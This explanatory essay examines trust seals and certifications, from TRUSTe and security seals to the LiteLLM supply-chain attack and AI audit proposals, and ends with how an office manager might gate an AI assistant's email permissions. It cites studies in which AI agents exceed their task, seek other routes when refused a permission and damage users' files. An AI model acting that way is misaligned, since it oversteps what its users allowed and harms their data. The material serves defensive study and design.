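*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether this happens in practice. Edelman studied TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites, whose members included Microsoft and eBay. His sample was about half a million of the most visited sites, according to a large American internet provider.

To judge which sites deserved trust, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its systems entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. They also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware, and checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. (Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

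| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Untrustworthy sites were 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal, so seeing the seal should have more than doubled a visitor's estimate of the odds that a site was untrustworthy. One possible explanation is that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The difference was smaller but still statistically significant. By a rough calculation from his coefficients, certified sites in this group were about one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy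 as uncertified ones.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool that sometimes rated sites too harshly and was not an authority on privacy. TRUSTe also said 12% of applicants failed and every successful applicant had to change something before being certified. Of four bad members Edelman had named, two had left the programme and one was still certified. The fourth had never had a seal and was on the member list because of a database error.

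The objection to SiteAdvisor is partly right. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a site could send or what its software could do, so a site could fail Edelman's test and still meet them. Signing up at one certified site led to 485 emails a week. Edelman replies that users seem to treat seals as general signs of good business practice, much as Houston and Taylor found with WebTrust. His result therefore measures how useful the seal was to people who read it that way, and doesn't show that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules.

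TRUSTe's other points are weaker. A 12% failure rate is reassuring only if the applicants who failed were worse than those who passed. The database error matters more, because Edelman relied on the same member list. But seal holders would still look worse than other sites unless about 28 of the 50 untrustworthy members were listed by mistake.

BBBOnLine's seal came from the Better Business Bureau, an American network of business associations, and appears to have done better. With only three untrustworthy sites in the sample, however, the true rate could be as high as 3%, so the seal's value is uncertain. (Among complex sites, the published coefficient for this seal is negative, although not significantly so, and the text describes the favourable result as holding up.)

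The two certifiers charged similar fees, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine, so the fee probably doesn't explain the difference. BBBOnLine had about three dozen privacy rules and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. Unlike a flat fee, a detailed review is a greater obstacle to a dishonest company than to an honest one. But BBBOnLine's review was slow. It reported only 631 certificates in total and later closed the programme to new applicants.

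If buyers learned that a seal was worthless, they would ignore it and sellers would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that worthless seals survive because some buyers never learn this and others learn it slowly. Slow learners judge a seal by the sellers who got it early, so worse sellers can get it later and profit from the reputation the early ones earned. The quality of sellers with the seal should then decline over time.

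TRUSTe's old member lists fit this prediction. The share of untrustworthy members was 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. None of the 61 members in July 1998 were untrustworthy, but by the rule of three, the underlying rate could still have been almost 5%. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed they had always behaved as they did when he studied them. The figures therefore show that TRUSTe admitted more sites of the kind he later rated as bad, but not whether the conduct of individual sites got worse.

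### Certifiers that earn nothing from a rejection

A certifier could make its rules stricter, but rejecting more applicants would reduce its income. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that certifiers earn a fee for each certificate they issue and nothing for rejecting an applicant. If all 1,000 sellers in the example applied, the certifier would reject about 88 and give up almost 9% of its possible income. Charging for the application instead of the certificate removes this loss, but the certifier still depends on income from renewals, which it can't get from companies it rejects.

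A lenient certifier may eventually lose its reputation, but it collects fees in the meantime. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, according to a fact sheet that Edelman cites. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change its practices. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public expulsion of Gratis Internet before New York's attorney general sued the company. Edelman writes that TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it, and that the lawsuit uncovered the sale of 7.2 million users' personal details.

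TRUSTe's terms also prohibited users from relying on its certifications. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable when they fail to meet a reasonable standard of care, so that a wrongly issued certificate could cost them more than the fee. He also suggests regulators require certifiers to publish complaints about the sites they certify.

A certifier paid by its applicants can still be strict, but it needs a reason other than the fees. BBBOnLine charged its applicants too, and Edelman attributes its stricter reviews to the Better Business Bureau's tradition of self-regulation.

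### Security seals on vulnerable websites

Security seals were more specific than TRUSTe's. A website that displayed one claimed that a security company had scanned it and found no vulnerabilities and, with some seals, no malware. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) examined ten companies that sold such seals for $84 to $2,388 a year. It found 8,302 websites with the seals, of which more than a third were shops.

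The sellers' advertising featured customers who said their sales had risen by 5–20% after they bought a seal. For a shop with sales of $100,000 a year, a 5% rise would add $5,000. Testimonials are poor evidence of the real effect, but a shop owner who believed them would have a reason to buy a seal whether or not the shop was secure.

The researchers compared 2,238 websites with seals to 2,238 without, choosing sites of similar popularity in the same category. They looked for nine outward signs of good or bad security practice and found a significant difference in three. Websites with seals more often protected their cookies from being read by scripts (42% against 30%). Websites without seals more often protected their forms against forged requests (12% against 6%) and stopped other sites from displaying their pages in a frame (5% against 4%). These results give little reason to think that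 a seal identified a more careful owner.

The researchers also asked 1,000 websites with seals for permission to test them by hand. Nine agreed. With one working day for each website, they found severe vulnerabilities in seven. Six of the nine had easily discovered flaws that the seal provider had missed. At three of the four shops they analysed, they could order goods or services at any price. They found a flaw in another shop before any test, when its contact form produced a database error because their message contained the word "don't".

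The results show that a website could hold a seal and have serious flaws, but not that certified websites were worse than others. Nine volunteers are a small and unusual sample, and the researchers didn't test websites without seals in the same way.

The researchers built a web shop with 12 known flaws to measure what the scanners missed, then bought seals or free trials from eight of the providers. The best provider found 5 of the 11 flaws its service covered, and two providers found none. Three ordinary vulnerability scanners found 5 or 6 of the 11. Because the researchers had planted the flaws, these results give miss rates, but only for this shop and this mix of flaws.

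When a scan found a problem, most providers gave the owner up to a week to fix it before making the seal invisible, so visitors could not tell a website that had failed the scan from one that had never applied.

### LiteLLM and Delve

In March 2026, a series of events lasting less than two weeks raised the question of what a certificate covers. They involved LiteLLM, software that many AI applications use and that gives developers a single interface to more than 100 AI models. The company listed two security certifications on its website. One was SOC 2 Type 2, an accountant's report on a company's controls, and the other was ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

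- **18 March:** An anonymous author called Deepdelver accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain such certifications, of faking compliance, as reported by Sherry, in *The Delve Scandal*. According to The American Bazaar, the author claimed to work at a former client and alleged that Delve fabricated evidence and wrote conclusions for auditors who approved them without question.
- **19 March:** Attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, a security scanner, according to its maintainer.
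- **20 March:** Delve denied the allegations. TechInformed reports its statement that it does not carry out audits or issue fake reports, and that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports.
- **24 March:** Two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and stayed there for about 40 minutes. They collected passwords and access keys and sent them to an outside address, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). On the same day, Delve offered its customers free re-audits and security tests.
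- **26 March:** TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work.
- **30 March:** LiteLLM announced that it would seek new certifications with the help of Vanta, another compliance company, and was looking for independent auditors. The announcement didn't name Delve.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give the company's explanation of the attack in *Security Townhall Updates*. LiteLLM ran Trivy as a security check in its release process without fixing which version to use. Because every step of the process shared one environment, a compromised copy of Trivy could read the long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The attackers apparently took those passwords and uploaded their own packages.

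LiteLLM has confirmed the attack, and its explanation doesn't involve Delve. The attack doesn't support the claim that Delve fabricated evidence, since companies with honest certificates also get hacked. That claim comes from an anonymous author, and Delve denies it. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* describes the dispute as still unfolding.

Even a sound SOC 2 report would not have shown that a particular release was safe. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants describes a SOC 2 examination as a report on controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 2 report covers how those controls worked over a past period. It might describe the company's restrictions on who can publish software, but no auditor examined the packages that appeared on the morning of 24 March.

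The certification is still relevant, because letting any step of a release process read passwords is a weakness in the company's controls that a thorough examination might have found. It is unclear whether LiteLLM's earlier audit looked for this. If an auditor had found the weakness and LiteLLM had fixed it, the attack would have been harder, but a customer still couldn't have inferred from the report that every later release was clean.

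In August, OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reported that the attack reached more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. These figures come from an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, so they need confirmation.

After attackers bypassed its official release process in March to publish a malicious version, LiteLLM tightened that process and began signing some of its releases so that users could check where they came from. A signature can help users detect a release that bypassed the official process. But LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version. A valid signature could show where that release came from, but not that it was safe to run.

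### The audit expectation gap

Financial auditors have long faced a similar misunderstanding. Many people think that a clean audit means a company is healthy and free of fraud. The auditor's actual opinion is narrower: the accounts give a fair picture in all important respects, with reasonable but not absolute assurance. Accountants call the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what it gets the audit expectation gap. (This differs from the audit gap in AI law, which concerns access to evidence.)

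Accounting researchers trace the gap to several causes. Readers may expect more than any audit could provide, the standards may require too little, or auditors may fall short of them. All three can occur with badges. A customer who expects a SOC 2 report to cover tomorrow's software release expects too much. TRUSTe's rules arguably required too little, because they did not cover junk mail and spyware. The security-seal companies fell short of their own advertising when they missed most of the planted flaws.

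The remedy depends on the cause. A clearer explanation of scope would help the SOC 2 customer, but it wouldn't have improved the security scanners. If the allegation against Delve were true, the fabricated evidence would be worse than any of these problems, because it would mislead even a reader who fully understood the scope.

Mondaq notes that buyers may assume a SOC 2 report provides real-time assurance, and that reports of "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of companies should invite scrutiny. For example, if each of 100 companies had an independent 5% chance of a reportable incident during its audit period, the chance that none had one would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A regulator who collected all of a certifier's reports could detect this pattern, which isn't visible to a customer who reads only one.

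### The case for independent AI certification

Despite this record, *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI needs more certification. It starts from George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If buyers can't tell a carefully built AI system from a careless one with the same marketing, they discount every company's claims equally. The careful company then can't charge more to recover what it spent on safety. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

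Voluntary disclosure probably won't give buyers reliable information about an AI system's weaknesses. Publishing those weaknesses helps a company's competitors and people who might sue it, so companies have a reason to say little. Buyers also can't verify what companies disclose. An independent certificate could give buyers a result they can compare across systems without every company having to publish its system's weaknesses.

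They reviewed ten existing instruments, including the EU's AI Act and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. None required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. Only one, a Swiss scheme called the Digital Trust Label, provided a strong signal to the market. The authors propose that a certification scheme should:

- produce standardised results that buyers can compare;
- evaluate systems in use as well as models;
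- measure benefits as well as risks;
- have independent governance;
- give buyers a signal they can act on.

The requirement to evaluate systems in use addresses trust transference directly, since the certificate would cover the whole system rather than just one part. The requirement for a simple signal could increase trust transference if buyers see only the signal.

The scheme would have several tiers, with higher tiers requiring stronger evidence of benefit. The lowest would use evidence that many responsible companies already have, such as test results and incident records. This keeps the cost low for honest companies, but it also makes the lowest tier attractive to dishonest ones unless the certifier checks that the records are genuine. The idea of tiers comes partly from LEED, a rating system for green buildings that gives partial credit across several criteria. Like an average score,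 partial credit can hide a serious failure. The scheme would also set a minimum standard for risk, which could prevent this if companies can't trade it against other scores.

Their model for adoption is SOC 2, which spread because large customers began to require it from suppliers. A similar requirement could solve much of the selection problem. If every supplier has to apply, good sellers no longer stay away, and in the invented market the share of bad sellers among badge holders returns to 1.1%. But the payment problem may get worse. A supplier that needs a certificate to win a contract has a reason to choose the quickest and cheapest certifier, and Mondaq observes that procurement teams may themselves put speed ahead of rigour. Deepdelver's central claim was that Delve achieved its speed by fabricating evidence. Whether or not it did, a market that rewards fast certificates tempts certifiers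 to do so.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise that certifiers can become too close to the industry. They call for public-interest governance, openness about methods and conflicts of interest, independent oversight, and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. Consistency checks would expose one lenient certifier among strict ones, but they would miss the problem if all the certifiers were lenient because the same kind of customer paid them.

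### Assurance levels and the choice of auditor

Brundage and colleagues propose more detailed safeguards for audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much confidence an audit can provide. At AAL-1, the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier AI developer to begin at AAL-1, and the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon.

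Publishing an audit's level should narrow the expectation gap. Two companies may both have "passed an audit" when one auditor read documents and the other inspected internal records, and the level would show the difference. Publishing the level could also help with selection. If AAL-2 audits are available and most leading companies get one, buyers may ask why a company stopped at AAL-1. That works only if buyers know which levels are available and care about the answer.

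The levels feasible today are weakest against a company willing to deceive its auditor, and such a company also has the most to gain from a certificate. AAL-2 should make deception harder by reducing the auditor's reliance on the company's word, but only AAL-4 is meant to rule it out. Until AAL-4 is feasible, penalties for misleading an auditor have to help deter dishonest companies from applying.

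Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Like resubmitting to a marketplace, trying several auditors raises the chance that a bad system passes. If each auditor has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing a bad system, a company that tries three and publishes only the best result has a 49% chance of a pass. Standard terms could prevent this by requiring companies to disclose every audit they start, including those they abandon.

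Other safeguards would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and make people wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would give auditors a reason to be strict even with clients who want leniency, provided that the supervisor re-examines enough audits to find the bad ones. TRUSTe had no comparable supervisor, and Edelman notes that the proof of violations came from outside complaints.

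None of these measures changes who pays. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Companies could, for example, pay into a common fund that assigns auditors and pays them a fixed fee. The auditor would then gain nothing from pleasing the company, although the fund would need protection from the same industry pressure.

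Alternatively, someone who would lose money after a false pass could pay for the check. Brundage and colleagues want governments to clarify insurance coverage for AI risks and to require audits in public procurement. An insurer that had to compensate the office manager's customers for a leaked client list would have a reason to hire a strict auditor. Unlike the publisher of an invoice file, it would also have a reason to ask whether anyone reads the assistant's messages before they go out.

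## How to report and use a passing result

Without such an insurer, the office manager has to ask that question herself. She can't tell from "passed, 96/100" what the scanner examined or what the pass entitles her to do. The marketplace could publish what the scanner examined along with the score, but she has to decide what the pass entitles her to do, since she controls the assistant's permissions.

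### The badge written out in full

In many industries, suppliers declare in writing which standard a product meets and how they tested it. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed similar declarations for AI services. A supplier would list what the service is for, which situations it was tested in, how it may respond in others and which tasks nobody should use it for. The sheets would describe the finished service as well as its parts. The paper also called for standard metrics and test conditions, because suppliers might otherwise choose flattering ones.

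A full statement of the invented badge might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the invoice file | Mistaken inference it should block |
|---|---|---|
| Object and version | Late-invoice instructions, version 2.3, with the file's hash | The pass also covers later versions |
| Property | No known malware, no instruction to copy mail to outside addresses, every tool declared | "Passed" means safe in every respect |
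| Method | 25 automated checks: full marks on 24, zero for a missing licence notice | 96 means a 96% chance that the file is safe |
| Test conditions | The scanner read the text, and nobody ran it with an assistant | Someone has seen an assistant use the file safely |
| Known error rates | The scanner passes 20% of bad files and 95% of good ones | A pass is proof |
| Assumptions | The assistant loads the file, understands it and obeys it | Safe instructions guarantee safe behaviour |
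| Exclusions | The assistant, its other files and tools, and incoming mail | The assistant has passed too |
| Issuer | The marketplace, which earns a commission on each download | The issuer gains nothing from a pass |
| Expiry | 90 days after the scan | An old pass is as good as a new one |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A confirmed complaint or a newly discovered threat, with a public notice | A file without a badge has never failed a check |

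Reporting the error rates guards against the verifier-as-oracle error, and reporting the assumptions and exclusions guards against trust transference. To work out her risk, the manager also needs to know what share of submitted files are bad, which the marketplace can estimate better than she can. If the marketplace has never measured its false-pass rate, it should report that rate as "unknown".

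A badge is too small for all ten rows, so it could carry a short version, such as "Version 2.3 scanned on 1 October. We did not test your assistant", with a link to the rest.

### Scope language in SwarmScore and Kantara's mark

*SwarmScore V2 Canary* (Stone, 2026) proposes a reputation score for assistants that sell services on marketplaces, and limits how the score may be reported. One part is a Safety Score out of 100, based on "canary" tests, in which the platform sends an assistant hostile prompts in separate sessions and grades its refusals. The September version states that the results apply only to the tested library of prompts and "MUST NOT be represented as a general safety certification". Every published score must include the library's version, its cut-off date and a disclaimer. Marketplaces may write "Safety Score" but not "Safety Certified".

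The March version already had the required fields and the ban on "Safety Certified", but not the "MUST NOT" sentence. Instead, Stone called covert testing "more honest than self-reporting" and wrote that it reveals the truth about an agent's safety behaviour. He claimed that separate test sessions eliminate harm to buyers as a legal concern, whereas the September version claims only a reduced risk. He also told operators, without giving data, that most agents score above 75, a line the September version drops.

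Careful wording hasn't solved every problem. In the September version's sample record, the disclaimer refers to 52 known attacks, but the agent had taken only 18 tests in 90 days. If each test uses one prompt, the agent faced at most 18 of the 52 attacks in that period. The draft describes scores as predicting behaviour with real buyers, but it also lists this as an assumption that still needs testing. An agent without enough tests gets an interim safety score of up to 70, calculated from its record of completing tasks and payments. This formula builds in trust transference, although the draft labels such scores "inferred" and bars these agents from the higher trust tiers. The draft's worked example also contains an arithmetic error, giving a score of 75 when the formula gives 89.

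SwarmScore is an Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and they expire after six months. *SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026) calls the companion proposal a "community-governed open standard", but the IETF's tracker lists it as an individual's draft with no intended status as a published specification. Treating its presence on the IETF's website as approval is much the same mistake as reading too much into a badge.

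The Kantara Initiative, which certifies digital identity services, already issues a mark with a limited scope. Its board treasurer, Renee Hunter, told a workshop that certification covers "a specific, defined service scope" and not the whole company, according to Biometric Update's *Certification becoming trust signal for procurement and market positioning*. She added that it can't guarantee a vendor is immune to fraud or breaches, and that buyers still need to do their own checks. Kantara audits certified services every year and can remove the mark.

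Hunter also advised companies to lead with the mark, because it "terminates a particular objection in the sales process". (She works for Proof, a company that uses its certifications in its marketing.) But a buyer who stops objecting after seeing the mark is unlikely to ask which service it covers.

### Letting a pass unlock only what it covers

The pass gives the manager a reason to load the invoice file and let the assistant write drafts from it. Before letting the assistant send reminders without approval, she could require all of the following:

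- the installed version of the file has a current pass;
- the mail server refuses outside addresses, and she has tried it;
- the assistant has handled a set of invented emails well, including hostile ones;
- someone regularly reviews a sample of what it sends.

If any condition fails, approvals stay on, as under the all-or-nothing rule of Verification Coverage. The badge meets only some of these conditions, however high the score.

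The permission should also be as narrow as the evidence for it. If she has tested only reminders to existing customers, the assistant should be able to send only those, without attachments. The setting she changed removed approvals for the whole mail account. If the software offers nothing narrower, she should leave approvals on.

Limiting where an assistant may act doesn't fully limit what it does there. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than the task required. The study also notes that agents are designed to look for another route when someone refuses them a permission. An operator who blocks outside email therefore also needs to block file-sharing links.

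A permission can also become outdated. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. When the model, tools, files or the assistant's access to data change, the manager should turn approvals back on and repeat her test emails. Stone's draft would make a score provisional for 30 days after a major model update, and 30 days seems a reasonable starting point for approvals too.

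### Checking consequential actions when they occur

Some actions deserve a check every time, even after a passing result. For this firm, they might include sending an attachment, writing to a new address and changing bank details. When the action occurs, the manager can see the recipient and the content, which were not available to the marketplace's scanner.

Even then, she may not see enough to judge the message. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Saving the client list to a shared folder might be harmless, and so might sending a customer a link to that folder, but doing both would leak the list. The approval screen should therefore show what the link opens and which earlier steps led to the message. The paper also cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the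 one the software carries out, so the software should send exactly the draft she approved.

Approval screens often fail in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them (36%). In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Because the reports only cover cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often a prompt prevented damage. They do suggest that agents should ask for approval rarely and state the consequences when they do, for example "This sends 214 customers' details to an address you have never used".

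A long run of approvals isn't a good reason to ask for approval less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving rather than growing trust.

### Reviewing a random sample

Most routine reminders would then go out unread. Suppose the assistant sends 1,000 a month, 20 of them bad, and the manager later reads a random sample of 100. At three minutes each, this takes five hours instead of 50. Each bad message has a 10% chance of being in the sample. If she recognised every error, she would still have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of finding none of the bad messages.

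But reviewers miss errors. If she recognises 70% of those in her sample, each bad message has only a 7% chance of being sampled and recognised, and the chance that she finds none rises to about 0.93²⁰, or 23%. The chance that she finds none over two such months is about 5%.

A clean sample is also weaker evidence when the reviewer misses some errors. By the rule of three, if a perfect reviewer finds no errors in 100 messages, the error rate is below 3% with about 95% confidence. If the reviewer catches only a share r of the errors, the bound for n messages rises to 3/(rn). To estimate r, a colleague could slip 20 messages with planted errors into the sample. If the reviewer caught 14, the estimate would be 70% and the bound would be 4.3%. But the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, and at 46% the bound is 6.5%.

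She may also flag good messages by mistake. If p is the true share of bad messages and u the share of good ones that she wrongly flags, the share she flags overall is

q = rp + u(1 − p), so p = (q − u)/(r − u).

Suppose she flags 4 messages in 100 and u is 2%. The estimated error rate is 0.02/0.68, or 2.9%, instead of 4%. With so few flags, the true rate could be from zero to about 12%. A colleague can re-read the four flagged messages in a few minutes and remove the false alarms, but finding the errors she missed means re-reading the other 96 too.

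Random sampling shows whether routine quality is getting worse, but it's a poor defence against a rare disaster. If a single message in 1,000 contains the client list, she has a 7% chance of finding it, and by then the message has already been sent. The mail server's block and the attachment check have to prevent such a leak.

### Displays that make people think first

All these reviews depend on the manager thinking about what she reads. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make people think before they accept advice. They analysed results from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. In two ordinary designs, the advice and an explanation appeared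 immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click to see the advice.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 64% of answers with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Correct answers rose from 8% to 27% with the forcing designs. But people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing removed only part of the harm. The difference in following wrong advice wasn't significant for the whole task, including the replacement.

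Across all questions, including those where the AI's advice was wrong, participants did no better with the forcing designs than with the ordinary ones (57% against 56% for finding the ingredient). These averages imply that forcing reduced accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more from them.

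Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists forcing and second opinions as helpful and showing the AI's uncertainty as having no effect. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. This favours approval screens that let the manager check a recipient in seconds.

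Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied something closer to her work. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with a planted error. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some about both, and some answered none. The only significant difference in over-reliance was between the two kinds of question (Cramér's V = 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). Neither kind did significantly better than no questions, although according to the abstract the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. In a model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no questions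 (odds ratio 0.45). The study therefore gives little reason to add such questions to an approval screen.

Timing may matter more than the kind of prompt. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked laypeople to answer science questions and doctors to diagnose patients, with 20 to 30 participants in each condition. After every answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10. When trust was above 8, the assistant gave reasons its advice might be wrong. In those cases, over-reliance fell by 10–23% and accuracy rose by 8–20%. Giving such reasons every time helped less. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance on the science questions.

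This suggests interrupting an operator after a long run of good results, when complacency is most likely. But the method relied on people reporting their trust after every decision, and the researchers couldn't predict high or low trust accurately enough from behaviour alone. The office manager also rarely learns whether a message she approved was a mistake.

### If nobody reads the qualifications

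A full statement may have no effect if operators don't read it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that few users notice or understand permission screens when installing an app. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that disclaimers and extra clicks can reduce reliance by slowing people down.

In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants who read AI-generated information with a disclaimer still gave it an average trust rating of 3.84, above the midpoint of the scale. Some took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one reported more confidence because the AI seemed aware of its limits. There were also signs of banner blindness, the habit of ignoring text that looks like a standard notice.

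No published experiment appears to have tested whether a scope statement on a verification badge changes what operators allow an assistant to do. The closest evidence is the survey of social media badges, where participants supported the account with the badge only slightly more under a strict verification policy than under a weak one, even though the researchers had shown them the policy.

Relying on the manager to read the statement therefore seems unwise. If the marketplace also published it in machine-readable form, the assistant's software could enforce some of it. The software could cancel the pass when the file's hash changes or the expiry date arrives, and refuse to let a file's badge unlock permissions for the whole mail account. The scope would then limit what the manager can switch off, even if she hadn't read the table.

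Extra checks can also cause delay and make people reject good work. As a rough guide to the trade-off, forcing in the meal experiment raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, forcing helps overall only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time, since 5/(19 + 5) ≈ 0.21. For an assistant that gets 2% of messages wrong, a missed error would have to be about 13 times as harmful as a spoiled good message for forcing to be worthwhile. A leaked client list is easily that harmful, but a clumsy reminder probably isn't. The effects may be quite different for email, but this calculation is a reason to force a second look at attachments and new addresses and leave routine reminders to the monthly sample.

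### Which measures have evidence behind them

Of the measures described here, displays that make people think first have the most experimental support, though they fail in some tasks. Prompts timed to moments of high trust showed promise in one set of small experiments. The case for checking consequential actions is weaker than it may seem, because the data on approval screens mostly show how they fail.

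Random sampling and exact version numbers don't need a behavioural experiment in the same way. Probability theory shows what a sample can detect, although each firm still has to measure how many errors its own reviewer catches. A hash shows whether a file has changed. The manager can test the mail server's block herself.

Five measures are supported only by argument, not by experiments: stating a pass in full, requiring disclaimers, matching permissions to the scope of the verification, setting expiry dates and re-checking after changes. The argument for matching permissions is the strongest, because it limits what the assistant can do even if the manager misreads the badge. The full statement most needs an experiment, because it mostly helps people who read it.
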